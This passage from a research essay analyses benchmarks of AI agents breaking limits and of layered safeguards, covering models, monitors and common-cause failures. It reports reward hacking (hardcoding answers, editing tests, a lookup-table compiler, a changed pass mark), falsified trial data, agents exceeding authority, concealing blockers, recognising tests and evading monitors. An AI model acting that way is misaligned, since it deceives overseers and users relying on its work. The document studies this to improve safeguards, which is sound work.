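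Bt cotton has also caused a simpler kind of displacement, which did not require any insect to evolve. Farmers in northern China who planted it sprayed less insecticide against bollworms. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2010), in *Mirid Bug Outbreaks in Multiple Crops Correlated with Wide-Scale Adoption of Bt Cotton in China*, found that mirid bugs, which the cotton's toxin does not kill but the sprays had kept down, then multiplied and spread to fruit crops.

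### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Neuse and the Rhine are good evidence that a restriction in one place can move harm to another, but they don't show that the harm grows with capability. Nitrogen reaches the estuary because the algae upstream leave it unused, and the amount depends on the inflow, not on how well anything searches for a way around the restriction. Lakes don't pursue objectives either, and the closest thing to search in Lake 227 was competition between species, which brought in the nitrogen fixers.

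A larger virus population produces more variants for selection to act on, but selection cannot plan. If resistance requires three mutations, each intermediate form has to survive on its own, or all three mutations have to occur together by chance. Combination therapy works by making both unlikely. An AI agent that understands its safeguards can take two steps that bring no benefit on their own so that a third one will. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, isolating the verifier stopped most cheating, but it stopped hardly any once the attacking model could read the verifier's code. Defenses against such an attacker have no equivalent to the factor of 33,000 for each extra mutation.

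The comparison holds better for training and for repeated sampling, where much of the search is trial and error. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common, as selection does with useful traits, so a model rewarded for beating one safeguard at a time can build up to beating several. The greenhouse moths suggest testing this by training some copies of a model against two safeguards from the start and others against one and then both, then comparing how often each group gets past both.

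Another difference is that many resistant viruses and insects reproduce less well than susceptible ones once the drug or toxin is gone, so the susceptible ones can return. Refuges rely on susceptible insects remaining common. A coding agent that has learned to hardcode answers has no such disadvantage, since hardcoding is often less work than solving the problem. Suspending a safeguard for a while would create no pressure for the agent to lose its ability to get around it.

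## Do more capable AI systems break their limits more often?

A larger virus population produces resistant variants more often because it has more chances to mutate. More skill, by contrast, can make an AI model either more or less likely to cheat. A more skilful model is better at finding a cheat and making it work, but it can also do more of its tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating.

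Let $h$ be the share of tasks that a model can do honestly, $q$ the probability that it tries to cheat on a task it cannot do, and $e$ the probability that the attempt works. If the model never cheats on tasks it can do honestly, the share of tasks that it passes by cheating is

$$v = (1-h)\,q\,e.$$

Skill raises both $h$ and $e$, while training can change $q$ directly. Suppose two models are equally inclined to cheat:

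| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Can do honestly | 30% | 80% |
| Tries to cheat when it cannot | 50% | 50% |
| Attempt works | 40% | 90% |
| Passes by cheating, ordinary tasks | 14% | 9% |
| Passes by cheating, impossible tasks | 20% | 45% |

The stronger model cheats less than the weaker one on ordinary tasks, but more than twice as often on impossible tasks, where $h$ is zero for every model. Two benchmarks could therefore show opposite trends for the same pair of models, and something like this seems to have happened in the published evidence.

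### Tasks that nobody can do honestly

*ImpossibleBench* has the clearest upward trend. Zhong and colleagues tested eight models: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. They measured capability by each model's score on the original, solvable tasks. GPT-5 scored highest. It also passed 76% of the software-repair tasks in which one altered test contradicted the specification, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other.

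The same model passed only 2.9% of the self-contained programming puzzles with one altered test. The puzzles came with fewer tools, so the gap can't be attributed to the task alone. But a 26-fold difference within one model is larger than most differences between models, so a single cheating rate is weak evidence of how often a model cheats in general.

Since the researchers counted passes, a model that tried to cheat and failed looked the same as one that never tried. Part of the upward trend may therefore reflect stronger models being better at cheating ($e$) rather than more inclined to do it ($q$). *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some support for this. The study trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested them on two sets of programming problems. It reports less cheating on the harder set and attributes this to the cheats being harder to carry out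 there.

The methods also varied by developer. On the contradictory repair tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of their successful cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. A ban on editing tests that worked on the Claude models would still leave GPT-5 with several other methods. But Claude Opus 4.1 was also highly capable, so this looks more like a difference in training than in skill.

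### Tasks with an honest solution

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied the more ordinary case where a model could do the work but also has a shortcut. The tasks involve cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. An agent might find the answers in a nearby metadata file, or invent the output of a step instead of running it. A program classified each run from the logs, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 47 of 50 flagged runs and all 50 unflagged runs.

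Thaman tested 13 models and published each one's success rate beside its exploit rate. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

Of the two most successful models, one has nearly the lowest exploit rate and the other nearly the highest. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is about 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

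The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 12 to 15 percentage points higher in all four kinds of task. Their success rates differed by only 3.4 points, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap in exploit rates.

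Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in everything that followed their initial training, not just in the use of reinforcement learning. The comparison is still good evidence that training has a large effect on cheating. It also suggests one way that capability and cheating could rise together without one causing the other. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models more capable, and the same training may teach them to cheat. The Claude 4.5 models were also trained with reinforcement learning, and they show that learning to cheat is avoidable, at least on these tasks.

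Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but kept the same shortcuts. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls, up from 12. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chance could explain the increase for Sonnet alone, but not an increase in all 13 models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar result from text-based games, where most of the five models tested cheated more as the games became harder.

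These comparisons hold the model fixed, so differences in training cannot explain the results. They matter for the trend over time because people give stronger models harder work. If a new model can do twice as much honestly and its users assign it tasks twice as hard, $1-h$ may not change.

### When visible tests pass and hidden tests fail

The main evidence that stronger models do better comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming projects, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and could revise its program many times. The researchers then ran a second set of tests that the agents had never seen.

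The visible tests check features singly and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, so a correct program passes both sets. The gap is

$$\Delta = \text{share of visible tests passed} - \text{share of hidden tests passed}.$$

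In one case, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each database feature. Its program passed every visible test but failed 65% of the hidden ones because the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had created.

Zhao and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores had smaller average gaps between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests, though no model's gap reached zero. But nearly every model passed nearly every visible test, so the gap is close to the share of hidden tests a program fails. The trend therefore shows only that higher-scoring models write programs that work better.

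This matters to anyone relying on the visible tests, but it is weak evidence about a model's willingness to break a limit. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs like the database, whose author broke no rule but failed to build something whose parts worked together. In the equation, *SpecBench* mostly shows $h$ rising.

### Task size and search budget

The same experiments help separate skill from two other things that grow as AI develops. One is the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference program. That adds up to about 50 points from the smallest project to the largest. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

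They explain the trend much as Wang and Huang did for tools, saying that the number of possible interactions between features grows faster than the number of features. But the number of visible tests per thousand lines of code also falls, from about ten in the short projects (which average 53 tests for 5,100 lines) to about one in the long ones (54 tests for 45,600 lines). The increase might be smaller if the longer projects had proportionally more tests.

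Claude's C Compiler is an exception. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line program under human supervision, using a standard collection of over 900 test programs. On *SpecBench*'s compiler project, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents working alone. In nearly all its failures, it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The test collection used to build it contained only valid programs.

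The search budget also grows. Zhao and colleagues tracked each agent's gap as the agent made more revisions. The typical gap never closed, and the 90th percentile grew for several agents and search methods. If the gap only reflected unfinished work, it should have closed with more revisions.

In one run, an agent writing a C compiler produced a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new program looked up each test program it recognised and printed the stored answer, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

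The model's skill did not change between the two versions. The procedure tried more options and selected by a proxy, as in the experiments by Wachi and colleagues, where drawing more responses could return more unsafe ones. An earlier study by the same group, on programs for graphics processors, shows the effect at a larger scale. The share of programs that ran faster in isolation without speeding up their full workload rose from 26% after 10 steps of optimization to 58% after 100. Some of these programs may contain real improvements that were too small to matter, rather than cheats.

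Zhao and colleagues also strengthened the tests by adding visible ones that combine features. This cut the gap on the database project from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler, which they attribute to the difficulty of meeting many conflicting demands in tightly connected code. Several other projects hardly changed. The added tests helped where the agent could build the right thing but lacked the feedback to do so, and failed where the agent could not build it.

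### A fixed set of puzzles gets easier

*EvilGenie* studies a more familiar kind of cheating. Its May 2026 revision compares ten models on 154 hard programming puzzles, running each in the same simple software, and measures capability by the share of puzzles solved. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the more capable models cheated less, and so did the more recent ones. Across all developers, the paper reports no significant trend over time.

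Newer models could solve more of the same puzzles, so they had fewer occasions to cheat. A model that cheats on 10% of the puzzles it cannot solve cheats on 5% of all the puzzles if it solves half of them, and on 1% if it solves 90%. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out this explanation, and that cheating may only have moved to harder tasks.

Nine of the puzzles provide a partial check because their tests reject some correct answers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers on four of these nine, compared with one in 145 of the others. The decline among Anthropic's reasoning models also appeared on these nine, which suggests that some of it came from a lower inclination to cheat. But nine puzzles are a very small sample, and some of them leave almost no way to pass without cheating.

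### Rules that stand in the way of a goal

Coding tests cover only a narrow kind of limit. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in 40 simulated jobs, each with a performance target and an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent has to recruit 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or falsify the other patients' laboratory results. Four language models scored every run, and the researchers counted a run as a violation if its median score indicated intentional misconduct.

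Li, Fung and colleagues found violation rates across twelve models ranging from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. They did not measure capability, but they compared nine models with their predecessors. Violations fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT rose from 6.3% to 21.2%.

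Ignorance of the rules does not explain most of the violations. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the eleven that had committed violations each recognised at least 82% of its own violations as unethical.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is another set of workplace tests, with 97 scenarios in which an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one. The rule appears either in an internal document that the agent must read or in the user's instructions. Code checks whether the agent touched the protected item, so the scores do not depend on a judge's opinion.

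Twelve open models broke rules written in documents in 0.5% to 66.0% of runs. The range widened to 1.0% to 89.7% when the researchers told the agents to finish the job and sent them back to work whenever they stopped. Lee and colleagues did not measure capability either, but both studies include related models of different sizes. In the table of violation rates, the *Unfinished-Bench* figures are for rules in documents, without the pressure to finish.

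| Models | Study | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion parameters | Li, Fung and colleagues | 28.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion and Max | Li, Fung and colleagues | 43.8% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion | Lee and colleagues | 59.8% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 4, 12 and 31 billion | Lee and colleagues | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| GLM 5.3, Flash and full | Lee and colleagues | 2.6% | 0.5% |

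Rule-breaking does not consistently rise or fall with capability. In the first study, the increase for gpt-oss could easily be chance, since only the larger model broke a rule in ten runs and only the smaller one did in four. The gpt-oss increase in the second study may be an artefact, because the smaller model never touched the work tools in 19% of runs, compared with 6% for the larger one. Among runs that used the tools, the smaller model broke the rule more often (about 74%, compared with 69%). The increase for Gemma is harder to dismiss, but it reverses when the user states the rule, with the smaller model breaking it 5.2% of the time and the larger 1.5%.

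An AI system can easily look obedient in such tests because it can't do the task. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, Kimi K2.5 produced no experimental results in 99 of 178 judged runs. An agent that never starts work breaks few rules, and a later version that can do the job may break them more often.

Two examples from Li, Fung and colleagues show why a larger model could be more or less likely to break its limits. In one, an agent had to grade students, with a target pass rate of 85%. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program and got a true pass rate of 71%. The larger one read the program's code, found the setting for the pass mark, and changed it until every student passed. In the other, a hospital scenario with a cost target, the smaller Qwen model left out a scan to stay within budget. The larger one recognised that the patient might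 need urgent surgery, ordered the scan and missed the target.

Differences in violation rates depend much less on a model's size than on its developer. Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B are similar in size, but their violation rates for rules in documents were 2.1% and 66.0%. SocioHack, the loophole-finding experiment, did not establish a trend with capability either.

*Unfinished-Bench* isolates the effect of pressure to finish, because the same models did the same tasks with and without it. On average, the pressure raised violations of rules in documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. It also nearly doubled the median number of tool calls, but the instruction to finish seems to have mattered more than the extra turns. When Lee and colleagues sent agents back for another turn without telling them to continue, violations hardly changed, and half the added violations happened before any agent had been sent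 back. In *SpecBench*, by contrast, the search procedure kept the version with the best visible score, so extra attempts could do damage much more directly.

### OpenAI's newest models

The largest recent improvement is in how often agents exceed their authority. After a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra is also the more capable model, scoring 72.6% on a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

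Here the stronger model clearly complied better, even on tasks that it may be unable to do honestly. This does not show that greater capability caused the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "alignment values training", so the company was also working directly on the model's behaviour.

The next release had mixed results. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

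This could be displacement, where pressure against improper actions pushes the models towards concealing their failures, but the two measures could also have moved in opposite directions for other reasons. A separate change in training could have caused the omissions. For instance, OpenAI says the new models use fewer output tokens, the units of text a model writes, and a model trained to be brief might leave more out. A company that runs dozens of tests should also expect a few results to get worse by chance.

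Even if the measures are really connected, the models might not have become less honest. Suppose an old model and a new model each meet an obstacle in 100 tasks. The old model gets around it improperly in 30 tasks and stops in the other 70, and it fails to mention the obstacle in a tenth of those 70, or seven. The new model gets around it improperly in only 10 tasks and stops in 90. If it is as honest as the old model, it fails to mention the obstacle in nine tasks, because it stops more often and so has more failures to report.

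To demonstrate displacement, OpenAI would need to train two copies of one model, identical except for the training against improper actions, and count both kinds of failure on the same tasks. An easier experiment would use the instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduce the omissions. If improper actions increased when those instructions were present, that would be evidence that the two behaviours substitute for each other.

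A model can also break fewer rules in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If models get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, test results will increasingly understate how often strong models break rules in ordinary use.

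### What a controlled comparison would need

These benchmarks count different things, so averaging them would not settle the question. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and declined to calculate a combined effect for this reason. They conclude that researchers still understand too little about how capability scores relate to safety.

The main obstacle is that models differ in training as well as capability. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 come from companies with different data, different rewards and different views on what to train out. Even two sizes from one company may have received different amounts of safety training. A fair comparison would need several things that no existing study combines:

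- Models of several sizes that share one training recipe, including the safety training, or successive versions of one model saved during training.
- Tasks matched to each model, so that every model can do the same share honestly, along with some that none can do.
- Counts of attempted violations as well as successful ones, with runs in which the agent did nothing reported separately.
- Separate changes to the number of attempts and to the tools, with the model held fixed.

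*Countdown-Code* provides the closest evidence on the first point. It tracks individual models through reinforcement learning, recording both the score they are trained on and their true performance. Two models began cheating when their true performance stopped improving, and two others began as it fell. This is consistent with the idea that models start cheating when they can no longer improve honestly, though the timing alone doesn't show which change caused the other.

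Even a perfect measurement of this kind would leave out something important. A developer deciding whether to strengthen a rule needs to know how much the change will help, and whether it will help less as models improve. If $V(c, a)$ is the violation rate at capability $c$ and rule strength $a$, most of the studies above compare $V(\text{high}, a)$ with $V(\text{low}, a)$. The developer needs to compare

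$$V(\text{low}, 0) - V(\text{low}, 1) \quad \text{with} \quad V(\text{high}, 0) - V(\text{high}, 1).$$

Stronger models could break a rule more often overall and still respond better when the developer strengthens it, as in one case from *ImpossibleBench*. On the contradictory puzzles, the strictest instructions almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating but only cut the less capable o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. But on software repair, stricter wording only cut GPT-5's cheating from 66% to 54%. In *BAITBENCH*, judges found cheating in 57% of cases overall. Adding a rule about valid results reduced cheating by only 6 points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8 points more often with the rule.

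## Do several safeguards hold better than one strengthened safeguard?

A developer who wants coding agents to stop cheating can write a stricter rule, or keep the existing rule and add a different kind of safeguard. An experiment by Gomez allows a rough comparison of the two, using the nine *EvilGenie* problems whose tests reject some correct answers. An agent that fails such a test can report the defect, give up, hardcode the expected answers or edit the tests.

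Gomez tested two measures, a policy and a reporting channel, by giving the agents one, both, or neither. The policy was a document whose prohibitions included hardcoding answers and editing tests. The channel was a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer. Eight models attempted each problem five times in each condition, for a total of 360 runs per condition. A run counted as reward hacking if an AI judge found hardcoded answers in the final program or if a test file had changed.

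| | No channel | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 85 runs (23.6%) | 54 runs (15.0%) |
| Policy | 35 runs (9.7%) | 19 runs (5.3%) |

The agents solved between 50% and 54% of the problems in every condition, as measured by a corrected check that ignores the defects, so the drop in cheating did not come from giving up more often. They filed 154 reports, 153 of which named the real defect, and they also cheated in only two of the runs that produced these reports.

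### Did the two measures interact?

If the measures work independently, each removes the same proportion of hacking whether or not the other is present. The channel alone left 64% of the original hacking and the policy alone left 41%, so together they should leave 26%, a hacking rate of 6.2%. The observed rate was 5.3%, or 19 runs instead of the expected 22.

A developer who tested each measure alone would therefore have predicted the combined result fairly well. The pooled figures give little support to the substantive claim that safety is a joint property, though they don't rule out a moderate interaction. Even if every run were independent, the true ratio of observed to predicted hacking could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. Adding the policy did change how agents used the channel, raising the share of runs in which they filed reports from 16% to 26%.

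Gomez also tried a weaker rule, a short prompt instruction that defined reward hacking and told the agent to avoid it. With this instruction, the hacking rate was 16.9%. Replacing the instruction with the full policy cut hacking by 43%, and adding the channel to the policy cut it by a further 46%. Strengthening the rule and adding a second safeguard were about equally useful here. No one tested a rule stricter than the policy, so a stricter rule might have worked as well as the channel.

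The policy alone did not shift cheating from one method to the other. Hardcoding fell from 50 runs to 12, and test editing fell from 35 to 23. But the policy prohibited both methods by name, so this comparison did not test what happens when a developer restricts only one.

The short instruction comes closer to such a test. With it, hardcoding fell from 50 runs to 17, while editing rose from 35 to 44. Nearly all the increase in editing came from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose edits rose from 5 to 16. Its hardcoding stayed at 6, so the edits did not replace hardcoding. In all 16 cases its program was also correct. The instruction defined reward hacking as passing without a correct, general solution, and repairing a broken test alongside a correct program does not clearly fit that definition.

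Most of the edits in the main experiment were also of this kind. A stricter count includes only hardcoding and edits that got a wrong program accepted. It gives 52 runs with neither measure, 34 with the channel alone, 15 with the policy alone and 7 with both, compared with about 10 expected if the two measures worked independently. The pooled conclusion therefore does not depend on treating every edit as cheating.

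### The model that needed both

The pooled figures hide large differences between models. Four of the eight stopped hacking entirely with the policy alone. The other four did not:

| Hacked runs out of 45 | Neither | Channel | Policy | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 13 | 14 | 8 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 |
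| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash are consistent with the substantive claim. Each measure alone was followed by more hacking, and only the combination reduced it, so a developer who tested them separately would have rejected both.

The evidence for this is weak, however. The increases are only two and three runs out of 45. Even if the runs were independent, the gap between 8 and 16.5 could arise by chance about one time in six, and such a pattern could have appeared in any of eight models. The runs were not independent, because each model attempted the same nine problems five times, and hacking rates on those problems ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez estimates that, because of this clustering, the pooled comparison is about as informative as one with 27 independent runs per condition. The overall reduction from 23.6% to 5.3% holds under statistical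 methods that account for the clustering, but 45 runs are too few to establish how the measures interact within one model.

It is also unclear why combining the measures reduced hacking. With both in place, Gemini 3.5 Flash never used the channel, so reporting cannot be the reason it hacked less. The policy-only prompt told agents not to complete a task that conflicted with the policy, while the combined prompt told them to escalate the conflict and added that this did not count as failing. Gomez acknowledges that part of the combined effect may come from this change in wording.

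Gomez expects reporting channels to keep working as agents improve, because a better agent finds more defects to report, while a sandbox has to withstand stronger escape attempts. But a better agent could also exploit the defects it finds, so the outcome depends on its willingness to report them. The experiment did not vary capability, so it did not test whether reporting channels keep working as agents improve.

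### When safeguards fail on the same occasions

Both of Gomez's measures affect what an agent chooses to do. Other safeguards check the same action one after another, and harm occurs only if they all miss it.

Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and half of each one's failures come from a condition that defeats all three. That condition occurs 5% of the time, so all three fail together at least 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent.

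Reliability engineers call the shared proportion of failures the beta factor, $\beta$. If each of $n$ safeguards fails with probability $p$, the probability that all fail is

$$\beta p + (1-\beta p)\,q^n, \qquad q = \frac{p-\beta p}{1-\beta p},$$

where $q$ is the chance that one safeguard fails when the shared condition is absent. With $p = 10\%$:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three | Ten |
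|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | one in ten billion |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding safeguards of the same kind cannot bring the probability that they all fail below $\beta p$, where $p$ is the probability that one safeguard fails and $\beta$ is the share of failures that have a common cause. If half of all failures have a common cause, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together at least 5% of the time, so one safeguard strengthened until it fails 4% of the time is better. If failures are independent, a single safeguard would have to fail only once in a thousand times to match three that each fail 10% of the time. Whether several safeguards hold better than one strengthened safeguard therefore depends on $\beta$, the engineering counterpart of cross-resistance in insects.

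Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions miss the same ones. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that a safeguard should block. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

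Pairing a judge with a filter that matches fixed patterns in the text worked much better. The filter alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the filter and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang found no clear link between the filter's errors and the judges', but seven shared misses were too few to establish that the errors were independent.

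The same study shows that strengthening one safeguard can achieve nothing. Yang added more patterns to the filter, which cut its misses by a fifth when measured alone. But the larger filter caught no additional actions that any set of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught nearly everything the new patterns caught.

Safeguards of different kinds must each still work well. The filter missed 53% of a set of actions that its patterns were not designed for. Nobody adapted attacks to get past both layers, as a determined attacker would. Some of the judges' shared misses may also reflect actions that are hard to recognise rather than a common flaw in the judges. Yang's estimates of how much this difficulty explains range from 32% to 62%.

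Safeguards may also share more of their failures as capability grows. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites earlier research that found the errors of different AI models became more correlated as the models became more capable. Suppose two judges each halve their miss rate from 10% to 5%, while the share of misses with a common cause rises from half to 80%. The rate at which both miss then falls only from 5.3% to 4.0%.

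Correlated failures reduce the benefit of redundancy but do not eliminate it. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

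Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, there would have been less than one failure on average. Adding the extra programs was therefore worthwhile, but a developer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

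Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. They consider seven conditions that might defeat a method:

- It costs so much that developers don't use it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
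- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way.

Their table marks where each of seven techniques may fail:

| Technique | What developers do | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train on people's ratings | Everywhere except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | Train on another AI's ratings, based on written principles | Everywhere except cost |
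| Weak-to-strong generalization | Train a strong model under a weaker supervisor | Everywhere except cost |
| Debate | Train AIs to argue opposing sides before a judge | Everywhere except deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Adjust a model's internal activations | Deception, generalization |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but does not act | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
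| Iterated amplification | Have a person split tasks among AIs, then train a stronger AI on the results | Cost, generalization |

The feedback-based techniques that need few extra resources share almost all their weaknesses, so Dung and Mai consider it risky to depend on them. They recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness these two share is in generalization.

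The argument helps locate common causes but does not establish how large $\beta$ is. Techniques that share a weakness may not all fail together. Suppose a condition holds 20% of the time, and while it holds each of three techniques fails half the time, independently of the others. Each technique then fails 10% of the time, and all three fail together 2.5% of the time. That is 25 times the rate under full independence, but half the rate in the earlier example, where the shared condition defeated every technique. Dung and Mai's table, which rests on argument rather than measured rates, is compatible with either result.

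Some of the entries are also uncertain. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write elsewhere in the paper that it may be prone to both. The conditions differ greatly in breadth too. "Dangerous generalization" covers so many possible errors that two techniques could both be vulnerable to it and still fail in quite different situations.

Their recommended pair, representation engineering and debate, provides less depth than it seems to. If the table is right, only representation engineering of the two holds up under capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment or difficult evaluation, and only debate holds up against early deception. The pair covers most of the list, but if the technique that works under one of those conditions fails, the other can't be relied on as a backup. Defence in depth would require at least two techniques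 that work under the same condition and fail for different reasons.

Yang's measurements broadly support the argument, since two AI judges overlapped heavily while a judge and a pattern filter hardly overlapped. They also suggest that the most independent safeguards to combine with these techniques may be ones that are not in the table. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, testing and access controls to keep their analysis focused, but they expect such measures to be useful in a wider defence because they are so different from the techniques in the table.

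### Leveson's systems view

Safeguards can also all work as designed while the system causes harm. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, and that accidents happen when nothing adequately controls how its parts behave together. An engineer can test how reliable a valve is, but that test alone won't show whether the chemical plant is safe.

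NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is one of Leveson's examples. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a brief signal from the landing legs as they unfolded. The software treated this signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was well above the surface. The legs and the software each did what their designers had specified. A backup computer running the same software would have shut off the engines too.

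Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal mathematical version. Let $u_1$ be the ability to read confidential customer files, $u_2$ the ability to send email outside the company, and $f$ a leak of the files. The only rule for combining abilities is

$$\{u_1, u_2\} \rightarrow f,$$

meaning that a system with both abilities can produce the leak. An agent with only $u_1$ cannot leak the files, and neither can an agent with only $u_2$. Both pass a safety check. If the company lets them work together, their combined abilities are $\{u_1, u_2\}$, and the leak becomes possible.

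This proves that approving each part does not amount to approving the whole. Spera acknowledges that computer scientists already knew this in other settings, and presents the theorem as a precise version for AI agents. The theorem depends on steps that require two or more abilities together. Such steps appeared in 42.6% of 900 examples from two public collections of multi-tool tasks, though nothing suggests that they were dangerous.

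The theorem shows very little about constraints, because it is about combining abilities. In Spera's model, taking an ability away never makes a safe system unsafe, so the model cannot represent displacement, or a rule that does harm when a developer tightens it. The counterexample even favours a single constraint. The leak requires both reading and sending, so a ban on either one prevents it. The company would need a second ban only if there were another route, such as printing the files.

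Checking all the abilities together is also easy in this model. A simple, fast procedure adds every ability that the existing ones make possible and stops when nothing new appears. The same procedure can decide whether a given set of abilities is a smallest dangerous combination, by testing the set and then testing it again with each ability removed in turn, although Spera states that this problem is computationally hard (coNP-complete). The real difficulty is knowing which combinations are dangerous, and the model takes that as given.

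*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) provides experimental evidence for the systems view. The researchers asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient. No program could meet both targets on these patients, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

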